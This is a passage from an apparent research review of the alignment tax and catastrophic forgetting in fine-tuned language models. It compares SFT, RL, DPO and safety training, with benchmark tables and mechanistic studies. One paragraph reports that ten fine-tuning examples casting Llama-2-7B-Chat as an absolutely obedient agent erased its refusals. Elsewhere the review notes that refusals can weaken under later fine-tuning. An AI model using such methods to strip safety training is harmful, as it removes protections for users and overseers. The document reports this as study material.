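The link between KL and forgetting may also still hold, since a lower learning rate could reduce forgetting by keeping the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs during training and found that neither the movement of the weights nor the loss on the new task distinguished the destructive runs from the harmless ones. Weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task. They do not list KL(base‖trained) among the quantities they examined, and measuring it on their runs would be an easy and useful test. If SFT at a low learning rate and SDFT fall on the same curve of forgetting against KL, the learning rate and the source of the text would be two ways of controlling KL.

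On-policy training still has a practical advantage, though a smaller one than its proponents first reported. Badly chosen settings hurt it less, and it did better on the bar exam, where SFT could not learn much without large updates. But it costs more to run, and it needs either a way to score answers or a model that can learn from a demonstration in its prompt.

A low learning rate isn't always the right choice either. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on long mathematics solutions, results outside mathematics were weak after a single pass through the data, and a smaller learning rate made them weaker. The number of passes mattered even with the same number of updates. After 640 updates, a model that had seen 2,500 examples eight times scored 63.4 per cent on instruction following, against 59.8 for one that had seen 20,000 examples once. The base model had scored 64.2. Long solutions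 are harder to learn than short answers, and a run with too low a learning rate or too few passes may end before the model recovers from an early dip in performance.

Human experts also wrote few of the demonstrations in these experiments. Language models wrote those for chemistry and the Princeton tasks, as well as the bar-exam explanations. People's answers tend to be less probable under the model being trained, so SFT on them might need larger updates, as it did for the bar exam, making it harder to find a gentle training setting that works.

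Most of the models trained in these experiments had 3 to 14 billion parameters, though a few were smaller or larger. The effect of size varied between experiments. SDFT's lead over SFT in chemistry grew with model size in the original study, while in the reruns SFT's losses on the bar exam shrank by nearly half between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Neither trend can safely be extrapolated to the much larger models that leading laboratories train.

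## Before-and-after tests of aligned models

A simpler kind of study scores a model before and after alignment training. The difference between the scores is the net change that a user of the finished model would notice. It rarely reveals the cause, because developers usually change the training text, method and settings at the same time.

### The first measurements

The tax that Askell and colleagues measured in 2021 was small, but so was the intervention. Besides placing sample conversations before each task, they tried "context distillation", which trains the effect of those conversations into the weights. The original model p₀ reads the conversations C and then predicts ordinary text X. The new model p learns to make the same predictions without seeing C:

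L = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

This resembles the self-distillation described above. Distillation and the prompt both slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word. Changing the format of the test questions changed the scores much more than either did. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment training might reduce performance more.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues reported larger losses in InstructGPT. For the RL stage they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restricts the size of each update. They saw scores fall on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and on French-to-English translation. They described this as a tax that appeared during RL, but their appendix also has scores for the model trained with SFT alone. For the 175-billion-parameter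 models, with and without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were:

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
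| Translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT alone lowered seven of the eight scores, so the alignment tax began before RL. The losses after PPO were mostly larger, especially on SQuAD and translation, but the pattern depended on model size. At the smallest size, the SFT model lost more than the PPO model on SQuAD without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 52.0, the SFT model 36.9 and the PPO model 45.4.

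The difference between the SFT and PPO columns doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the PPO models started from a different SFT run. The SFT models in the table were trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. The run used to initialise PPO lasted two epochs and mixed in 10 per cent pretraining text, and its scores are not in the table.

The DROP results suggest that SFT changed how the model phrased its answers more than its ability to work them out. Without worked examples, the SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3, and with them it scored slightly higher. DROP scores depend on word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" gets an F1 score of only 0.5 because two of its three words aren't in the reference. Contractors' demonstrations could easily have taught the model to write whole sentences, and worked examples would show it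 to answer with a bare phrase instead. The losses on SQuAD and translation persisted with worked examples, so format is a weaker explanation there.

Alignment training also raised some scores. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 27 per cent after SFT and 75 per cent after PPO.

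### Adding pretraining text to RL

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove the tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary pretraining text to RL. Training maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the SFT model it started from. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y, and r is the reward model's score for each answer. The term with β, set to 0.02, penalises answers that are much more likely under π than under π₀. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05, from its reward. The second average is over passages z from the pretraining data, and maximising it minimises the pretraining loss. Its weight γ was 27.8, and setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

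The researchers used eight pretraining passages for every RL answer, which doubled the training time. Contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with plain PPO.

PPO-ptx reduced the losses unevenly. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's. With worked examples in the prompt, the SQuAD loss disappeared, and PPO-ptx recovered roughly three-quarters of PPO's losses on translation and DROP. Without worked examples, it recovered only about a seventh of the DROP loss, which would be expected if that loss came mainly from a new answering style that training on customers' prompts was still reinforcing.

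Increasing β, a simpler alternative, did not work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised it to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and penalized departure from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. This is some evidence against the idea that a model keeps its abilities if it stays near the base model on the new task's prompts. The penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so the model may have drifted on other text. But training also began from weights that SFT had already changed, and the penalty may not have undone that damage.

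Later work found a similar pattern. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) reports a lower average score on a set of language tasks after SFT alone, without any RL. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and co-authors found that models lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that merging models' weights worked best among the remedies they tried.

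### Sparrow's negligible tax

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on the Chinchilla language model, had the opposite result. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports no significant difference on the general-knowledge test MMLU and no alignment tax on TruthfulQA. The paper compared Sparrow with Chinchilla given a dialogue prompt, so the results do not show whether the prompt itself lowered performance. The researchers trained only the top layers of the network and penalised departures from the initial model, both of which may have limited any loss of performance.

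The Sparrow and InstructGPT results don't necessarily conflict, since InstructGPT had done worse on tests other than MMLU and TruthfulQA. Sparrow did get worse on the BBQ benchmark, which describes a situation involving people from different social groups and then asks a question about them. In the ambiguous cases, the description doesn't contain the answer and the correct reply is "I don't know". Accuracy on these questions fell from 87 to 65 per cent after RL, because the model had become less likely to say that it didn't know. Its guesses tended to follow stereotypes.

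### A wider inventory of losses

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent set of before-and-after tests in *CapTrack*. They argue that forgetting should include any harmful drift in a model's behaviour as well as lost knowledge. Their 28 benchmarks cover what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, reasoning, other languages), what it does by default (whether it answers, how fully and in what style), and how reliably it follows instructions (formats, tools, long conversations).

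The researchers took seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures how much performance a finished assistant loses when adapted. They trained each model on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using 60,000 demonstrations for SFT or 126,000 preference pairs for DPO. They report each change relative to the original score, so a fall from 80 to 70 counts as −12.5 per cent.

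SFT lowered scores by 12.7 per cent on average. DPO lowered them by 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, even in a controlled run with matched training conditions. In the legal experiments, the changes after SFT depended heavily on the family:

| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the needed content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
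| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 per cent on a hard knowledge test and 0.7 per cent on instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent. A developer who ran only the two standard tests would have missed this decline. Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4 per cent. Gemma did worst on requests that left out some of the information needed. Its rate of attempting them fell by 54.9 per cent because it refused more often. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

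Some of these changes are matters of taste. A law firm may want shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and Thede and colleagues accept that drift isn't always harmful. Their 12.7 per cent average combines a decline in reasoning with a decline in the use of tables, so it doesn't measure the share of a model's ability that SFT destroys.

Specialised subject matter, here legal and medical text, is evidently not the main cause of the harm. The researchers replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a large general-purpose collection, in training their medium-sized models. The general data did slightly more harm to mathematics and reasoning and less to robustness when questions were reworded, so neither dataset was consistently better overall.

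The gap between SFT and DPO is relevant to the dispute over what causes forgetting. Every model trained on the same preference mixtures, so the answers can't have been each model's own. DPO was therefore largely off-policy too, yet it caused much less forgetting, probably because it limits how far a model moves from its starting point. But Thede and colleagues kept the training settings fixed across models and, unlike Joshi and colleagues, didn't tune SFT for retention, so gentler SFT might have narrowed the gap.

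### Safety demonstrations and reasoning

Reasoning models can lose far more than this when developers teach them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety demonstrations. Every answer in one dataset, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the answers in the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning before the refusal.

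| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The first two tests are the mathematics competition and the science questions from earlier sections, and MATH500 is another set of mathematics problems. The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model reasoning worse than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning performance less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. Learned refusals can weaken when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data.

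Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results for two other models suggest that the gain in safety is not proportional to the loss in reasoning. DeepSeek32B lost only 1.0 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, which a larger DeepSeek model had written, though its rate of harmful answers fell only modestly, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost 8.1 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

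The small loss in DeepSeek32B led the researchers to guess that text resembling the model's own does less harm. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets. They trained the model once on the original demonstrations and once on versions it had rewritten in its own words:

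| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on reasoning and gave safe answers 38.3 per cent of the time. Rewriting therefore prevented much of the loss on two datasets but little on the third. These experiments all used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The aggressive SFT run on tool use had the same rate, and Joshi and colleagues later improved its results by lowering the rate. Nobody knows how much of the safety tax would have remained if the model had been trained on the original text at a lower learning rate.

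Xie and colleagues' scoring may also exaggerate the damage. They allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, a tight limit for a model that writes long reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, scored only 19.2 per cent on their version of MATH500, but 74.7 per cent on a mathematics test run by Zhang and colleagues. The scoring may have missed correct answers written in an ordinary assistant's format. If training on DirectRefusal pushed s1.1-7B towards that format, part of its fall from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent on MATH500 would be due to the scoring.

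Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAVeR²* that reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning. They first fine-tuned the models on safety demonstrations, then used RL on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step they compared the update that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety update that opposed the reasoning update.

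This limits the claim in *Safety Tax* to training on safety data alone. It doesn't show that safety demonstrations had become harmless, because practice on reasoning problems could have offset any damage they did. Sun and colleagues also set the tax to zero whenever the overall reasoning score rises, so a model that loses five points to safety training and gains six from practice has a tax of zero.

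### Certainty and variety

Training can change how confident a model is, or how varied its answers are, without changing its accuracy. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence. Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of the honesty that an aligned assistant should have, but alignment training tends to damage it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites two earlier studies, by Kadavath and co-authors and by Zhu and co-authors, in which calibration got worse over successive stages of tuning.

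Suppose a pretrained model gives each of its answers to a set of questions a probability of 0.7, and 70 per cent of them are right. If fine-tuning only raises those probabilities to 0.95, the model's accuracy stays the same, but anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check will check too few.

InstructGPT shows the same kind of sharpening on pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". Ouyang and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice in bits, where 1 means no preference. The largest model's average fell from 0.74 to 0.50 after SFT, roughly equivalent to moving from a 79–21 split to an 89–11 split. It was 0.62 after PPO and 0.74 again after PPO-ptx. Because the pairs have no right answer, the lower entropy shows greater certainty but isn't evidence of worse calibration. The results also show that SFT on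 demonstrations can sharpen a model's choices without RL.

Variety matters most when people want a range of answers or a model of how people behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict people's behaviour. The base model did better in almost every pair. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But their direction was consistent across model families and sizes, and they grew with each generation of Qwen.

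Fine-tuning may have made the models worse at predicting people's choices because it sharpened their predictions, while people's choices are noisy. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the decline, because sharpening alone would leave the most likely choice unchanged and accuracy would not fall. Fine-tuning may also have changed which choice the models give the highest probability.

Individual answers can also become more alike. In the CapTrack experiments, answers were shorter and varied less in length after SFT, which might be an improvement for a customer-service bot.

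### Comparing two models fairly

Many studies compare a published pretrained model with the assistant its developer made from it, instead of training their own. These comparisons take little compute and cover large models, but the assistant has usually gone through SFT, preference training and RL in turn. If it does worse than the pretrained model, the cause could be any of these stages or an interaction between them.

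The results also vary with the test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared six such pairs on questions about how traits are distributed in real populations. On average, the instruction-tuned model did at least as well as its base model in every family. On some tasks the score rose from zero, which may only mean that the base model didn't answer in the form the test required. In that case, a before-and-after test makes knowledge the model already had look like a result of fine-tuning.

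A prompt that suits only one of the two models can cause equally severe failures. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test of detecting fake news, one version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had been trained as an assistant scored 1.3 per cent. The researchers think the prompt template probably didn't suit the model. The 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 61.1 per cent, close to the 63.6 per cent of its post-trained counterpart, and beat it by 83.1 to 60.3 in one part of the test. None of these gaps is a reliable measure of ability until someone has tested each model with a prompt that suits it.

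The models being compared can also generate answers by different methods. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on medical calculations, by 6.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 6.1 per cent for Kimi-K2. The base models used a decoding method designed to bring out step-by-step reasoning, while the tuned models used repeated random sampling. A problem also counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, which favours models that give varied answers. A tuned model could therefore score lower even if it was right more often on a single attempt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* cites the result, without these qualifications, as evidence that base models outperform aligned ones on reasoning.

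### Losses that disappear in an average

Even when both models are tested fairly, an average score can hide a large loss on one test. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to adjust the strength of alignment after training. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5 and raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.4 to 61.1. Its average over these and two tests of general knowledge fell by only 3.9 points. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same average rose by 1.3 points, although its mathematics score also fell.

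Two models can also have the same average score but different scores on individual tasks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on eight kinds of task. SmolLM-3B averaged 4.84 before alignment and 4.70 after either DPO or KTO, another preference method. DPO lowered its writing score from 3.80 to 2.90 and raised its reasoning score from 5.35 to 5.80, while KTO raised writing to 4.55 and lowered reasoning to 4.85.

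The measured size of the tax can therefore depend on the choice of tests. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over five benchmarks fell by 5.4 points after training on a large set of human preferences about helpfulness. The loss averaged 2.3 points on general knowledge and school science, but 9.3 on instruction following and school mathematics. Training on a random subset of the preferences reduced the average loss over all five benchmarks to 2.1 points, but the programming score fell by 7.3 points, twice as much as with the full set.

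## Studies of the network's internals and of whether lost abilities survive

When a fine-tuned model fails a test it used to pass, the ability may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but harder to call up. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning can't show which has happened. The difference matters because developers can often bring back a hidden ability with a better prompt or a little training, but have to teach an erased one again.

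Researchers look for hidden abilities by changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly or examining its internal activity. If the ability comes back, it must have survived in some form, unless the test itself taught it. If it doesn't come back, it may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to find it. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of image classifiers, calls the loss of a network's internal features "deep" forgetting and the loss of the final layer's ability to use them "shallow" forgetting.

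### Recovery with a different prompt

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, first posted in 2023) offered an early explanation of hidden abilities. A model must infer from the prompt which task it faces. Fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the new data, which suppresses older abilities without removing them. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should then restore the old behaviour.

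Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this explanation in *Knowing but Not Saying* and found similar recoveries. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, on multiple-choice medical questions with explained answers. Its score on the open trivia questions of TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent, although its multiple-choice scores on general knowledge held steady. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning. In 77.3 per cent of cases the new answer was too long or in the wrong format for the scoring, and putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90.0 per cent of the 300. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model answered.

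### Recovery with brief retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers to every harmful request in a benchmark. After fine-tuning for ten passes over ten examples that redefined it as an absolutely obedient agent, it gave none. Ten passes over ten refusals written by the original model then brought safe answers back to about 99 per cent. This is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, because refusing is easy to learn. A better test would fine-tune a model with no safety training on the same ten refusals and check whether it also started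 refusing nearly everything.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They pretrained a model from scratch on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, such as their birthday and employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, so this first task taught it a format but no new facts. A second task taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 updates of starting the second. To find out what had survived, the researchers took saved versions of the model, retrained each for one pass on half of the first task's questions, and tested it on the other half. This retraining could get the model answering questions again but could not teach it the facts in the test half. After retraining, the version saved at 150 updates scored nearly 100 per cent on the test half,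 and the version saved at the end of the second task, after 62,500 updates, scored 96 per cent. Nearly all the facts had therefore survived, despite the low accuracy before retraining.

The retraining used half of the questions about 100,000 people, which is a lot of data. But Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) present a similar idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They report that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, and that a model starts using a wrapped ability again after a few updates on a task that needs it.

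### How new facts can hide old ones

The second task did a surprising amount of harm, given that both tasks asked the same kinds of question. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used similar invented biographies to study how this can happen.

The researchers split the possible answers to each kind of question, such as the list of cities, into two halves. People in group A had answers only from the first half, and people in group B only from the second. After pretraining a model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. The model's recall of group A's facts collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of group A's facts partly recovered, even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and then declined slowly and permanently. Recall of group B's facts was mostly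 unaffected. When the new answers came from both halves, recall for both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The collapse happens because the easiest way to reduce the loss at first is to raise the scores of all second-half answers, whoever the question is about. Suppose that, for someone in group A, the correct city scores 5, the next-best first-half city scores 4 and the best second-half city scores 3. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every second-half city, the best of them reaches 6 and the model gives the wrong answer. The correct city still scores higher than every other first-half city, though, so the model has not lost the fact.

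The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the network's activity to a fixed overall size. A shared shift towards the second half therefore leaves less of that activity to represent individual facts. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with those facts, so training reduces it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across group A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

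They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. When the new facts were about the makers of real products, recall never recovered. The kind of product helps predict its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not undo it.

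Even then, the model still stored most of the old facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, the model could recall most of the old facts again. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts in the edit, but once it had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new ones.

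In the experiments with invented people, higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. Some of the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues avoided with gentler settings may therefore have been reversible, though the test scores they measured can't show whether it was.

### When hidden abilities disappear

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that hidden abilities are eventually lost. They pretrained a model on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of those ways.

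The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when one appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and predicted the next token correctly. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses responded differently to the learning rate. With the optimiser used here, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If successive updates point the same way, the distance the weight moves in t updates is proportional to ηt. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is proportional to η√t. The number of updates needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

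The loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of understanding the second. If this holds more widely, cutting the learning rate to a tenth delays the suppression of behaviour tenfold but the erasure of understanding a hundredfold. That would fit the long survival of facts in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, whose learning rate was a twentieth of Luo's usual one, although the models and tasks differed.

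The researchers disagree about the cause of the slow loss, though both of their explanations could be right. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random noise in the updates. They changed the loss function so that training stopped lowering the probability of the deleted expansions once it was low enough, and the model's understanding still decayed on the same schedule. Palit and colleagues attribute the slow loss to a more systematic drift, in which each old fact moves towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles.

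Fine-tuning can quickly erase an ability from a small model. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before the 100th update, but it recovered the language immediately if they added French back to the training data then. After about 100 updates, its internal representations of French began to degrade, and it relearned the language much less well. In larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw these two separate stages only in limited cases.

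### A head-by-head comparison of SFT and RL

Other researchers have looked for damage in "circuits", the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after SFT and RL on science questions. They considered only the model's 576 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

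To find a circuit, the researchers paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one with the answer options swapped or a different molecule. They ran the model on both and recorded the output of every head. Then they ran the original question again, mixing in outputs from the altered one:

mixed output of head h = (1 − mₕ) × original output + mₕ × altered output

Each head has its own mask mₕ, between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the masks to reduce

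−log P(target answer) + λ Σ mₕ

The first term rewards masks that make the model give the answer the swap is meant to produce. The second penalises every head used, so only heads that matter keep a high mask. The optimiser gradually pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 form the circuit. The researchers repeated the search for each model and measured each head's change by subtracting its mask in the base model from its mask after training. They called a head "vulnerable" if its mask was lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin.

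| | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the base circuit kept | – | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

The last row is not in the paper but is calculated from the size of the circuits. A random choice of 265 of the 576 heads would include, on average, 46 per cent of any other set, so the SFT circuit overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random one would. SFT and RL differed little while scores on the new task were low, but the gap widened as scores rose. SFT also concentrated the work in a few individually important heads, while RL spread it more evenly. Neither method particularly targeted the heads that had mattered most in the base model.

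Rojas Nunez and colleagues argue that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, because their RL model had a higher KL divergence from the base model and yet kept more of its earlier abilities. They suggest that RL can change a model's outputs while leaving much of the underlying computation in place.

However, they give no figures for the KL divergence or the retained abilities. They also measured KL on prompts from the retention tests. Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL predicted forgetting, measured it on the new task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

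The comparison of methods also has problems. The researchers say they started RL from the SFT model, so RL would have had to restore heads that SFT had dropped. But their graph of the training runs shows both methods starting with the base circuit intact. Searching for the circuit twice in the same model would show how much the result varies by chance.

The circuits also come from chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so their overlap doesn't show whether the heads needed for programming or common sense survived. At best, the study shows that RL preserved more of one circuit in one small model.

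### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving as it saw more text. But after fine-tuning on dialogues, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. They called this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

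The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because they had not been trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to show it at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Saved versions of a single model differ in learning rate as well as in how much text they have trained on, because developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models that had trained on more text lost more of their ability to predict it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. With enough pretraining, the added damage outweighed the benefit of training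 on more text.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, proposed a mechanism based on "sharpness", or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move:

1. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining lets the model settle in a sharper region.
2. During fine-tuning, updates from a sharper starting point change the model's internal representations more for each unit by which they reduce the new loss.
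3. Larger changes to the representations do more damage to earlier abilities.

In a simple case, the loss is ½λw², where λ is the sharpness, and an update with learning rate η changes the weight w to (1 − ηλ)w. The weight shrinks towards the minimum only if ηλ is below 2, so training can't settle anywhere sharper than 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, or sharper than 200 with a rate of 0.01. Nobody has proved that this limit holds for language models, since they are trained with more complicated methods. Still, in two language models, a measure of sharpness stayed flat while developers held the learning rate constant and rose steeply once they lowered it.

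For the second step, Rofin and colleagues examined individual fine-tuning updates. Larger updates rotated the representations in proportion to their size, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a full-sized update lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a half-sized one lowers the loss by 0.75 units and rotates them by half a degree. The smaller update then causes a third less rotation for the same reduction in loss. Starting from a sharper model had the same effect as using larger updates.

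The evidence for the third step comes from comparisons at equal training loss. In four models with 1 billion parameters, higher fine-tuning learning rates led to more rotation and lower scores on six general tests. The demonstrations were the same throughout, so this supports the view that tuning matters. But the models lost some ability at every learning rate, so a low rate reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

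Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that lowering the learning rate in pretraining causes the sharpness. They compared models by their fit to the training examples, so they can't say which setting best balances forgetting against performance on new examples. The timing of the drop in learning rate also doesn't fully explain the effect of overtraining, since longer pretraining made models more fragile even when the learning rate ended at zero in every run. But longer runs make more updates at low learning rates, which might account for some of the added fragility.

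Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the explanation by changing how they pretrained the models. They start from an approximation that holds for small changes to a well-trained model:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature in that direction)

In the formula, damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance. This may explain why distance alone predicted forgetting poorly in earlier experiments, since moves of equal length can do very different amounts of damage if the curvature differs. In practice, the formula usually overestimated the damage.

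They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training towards flatter regions. After fine-tuning on code, the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well. Shortening the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model slightly worse. That result is more direct evidence for the role of the learning rate than Rofin's comparisons of existing models.

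Watts and colleagues then applied the method to a late stage of training for OLMo-2-1B. It reduced forgetting by 31 and 22 per cent after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, and by 35 per cent after fine-tuning on general instruction data. It didn't help when they fine-tuned on text about music, and they don't know why.

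## Tests of methods for limiting forgetting

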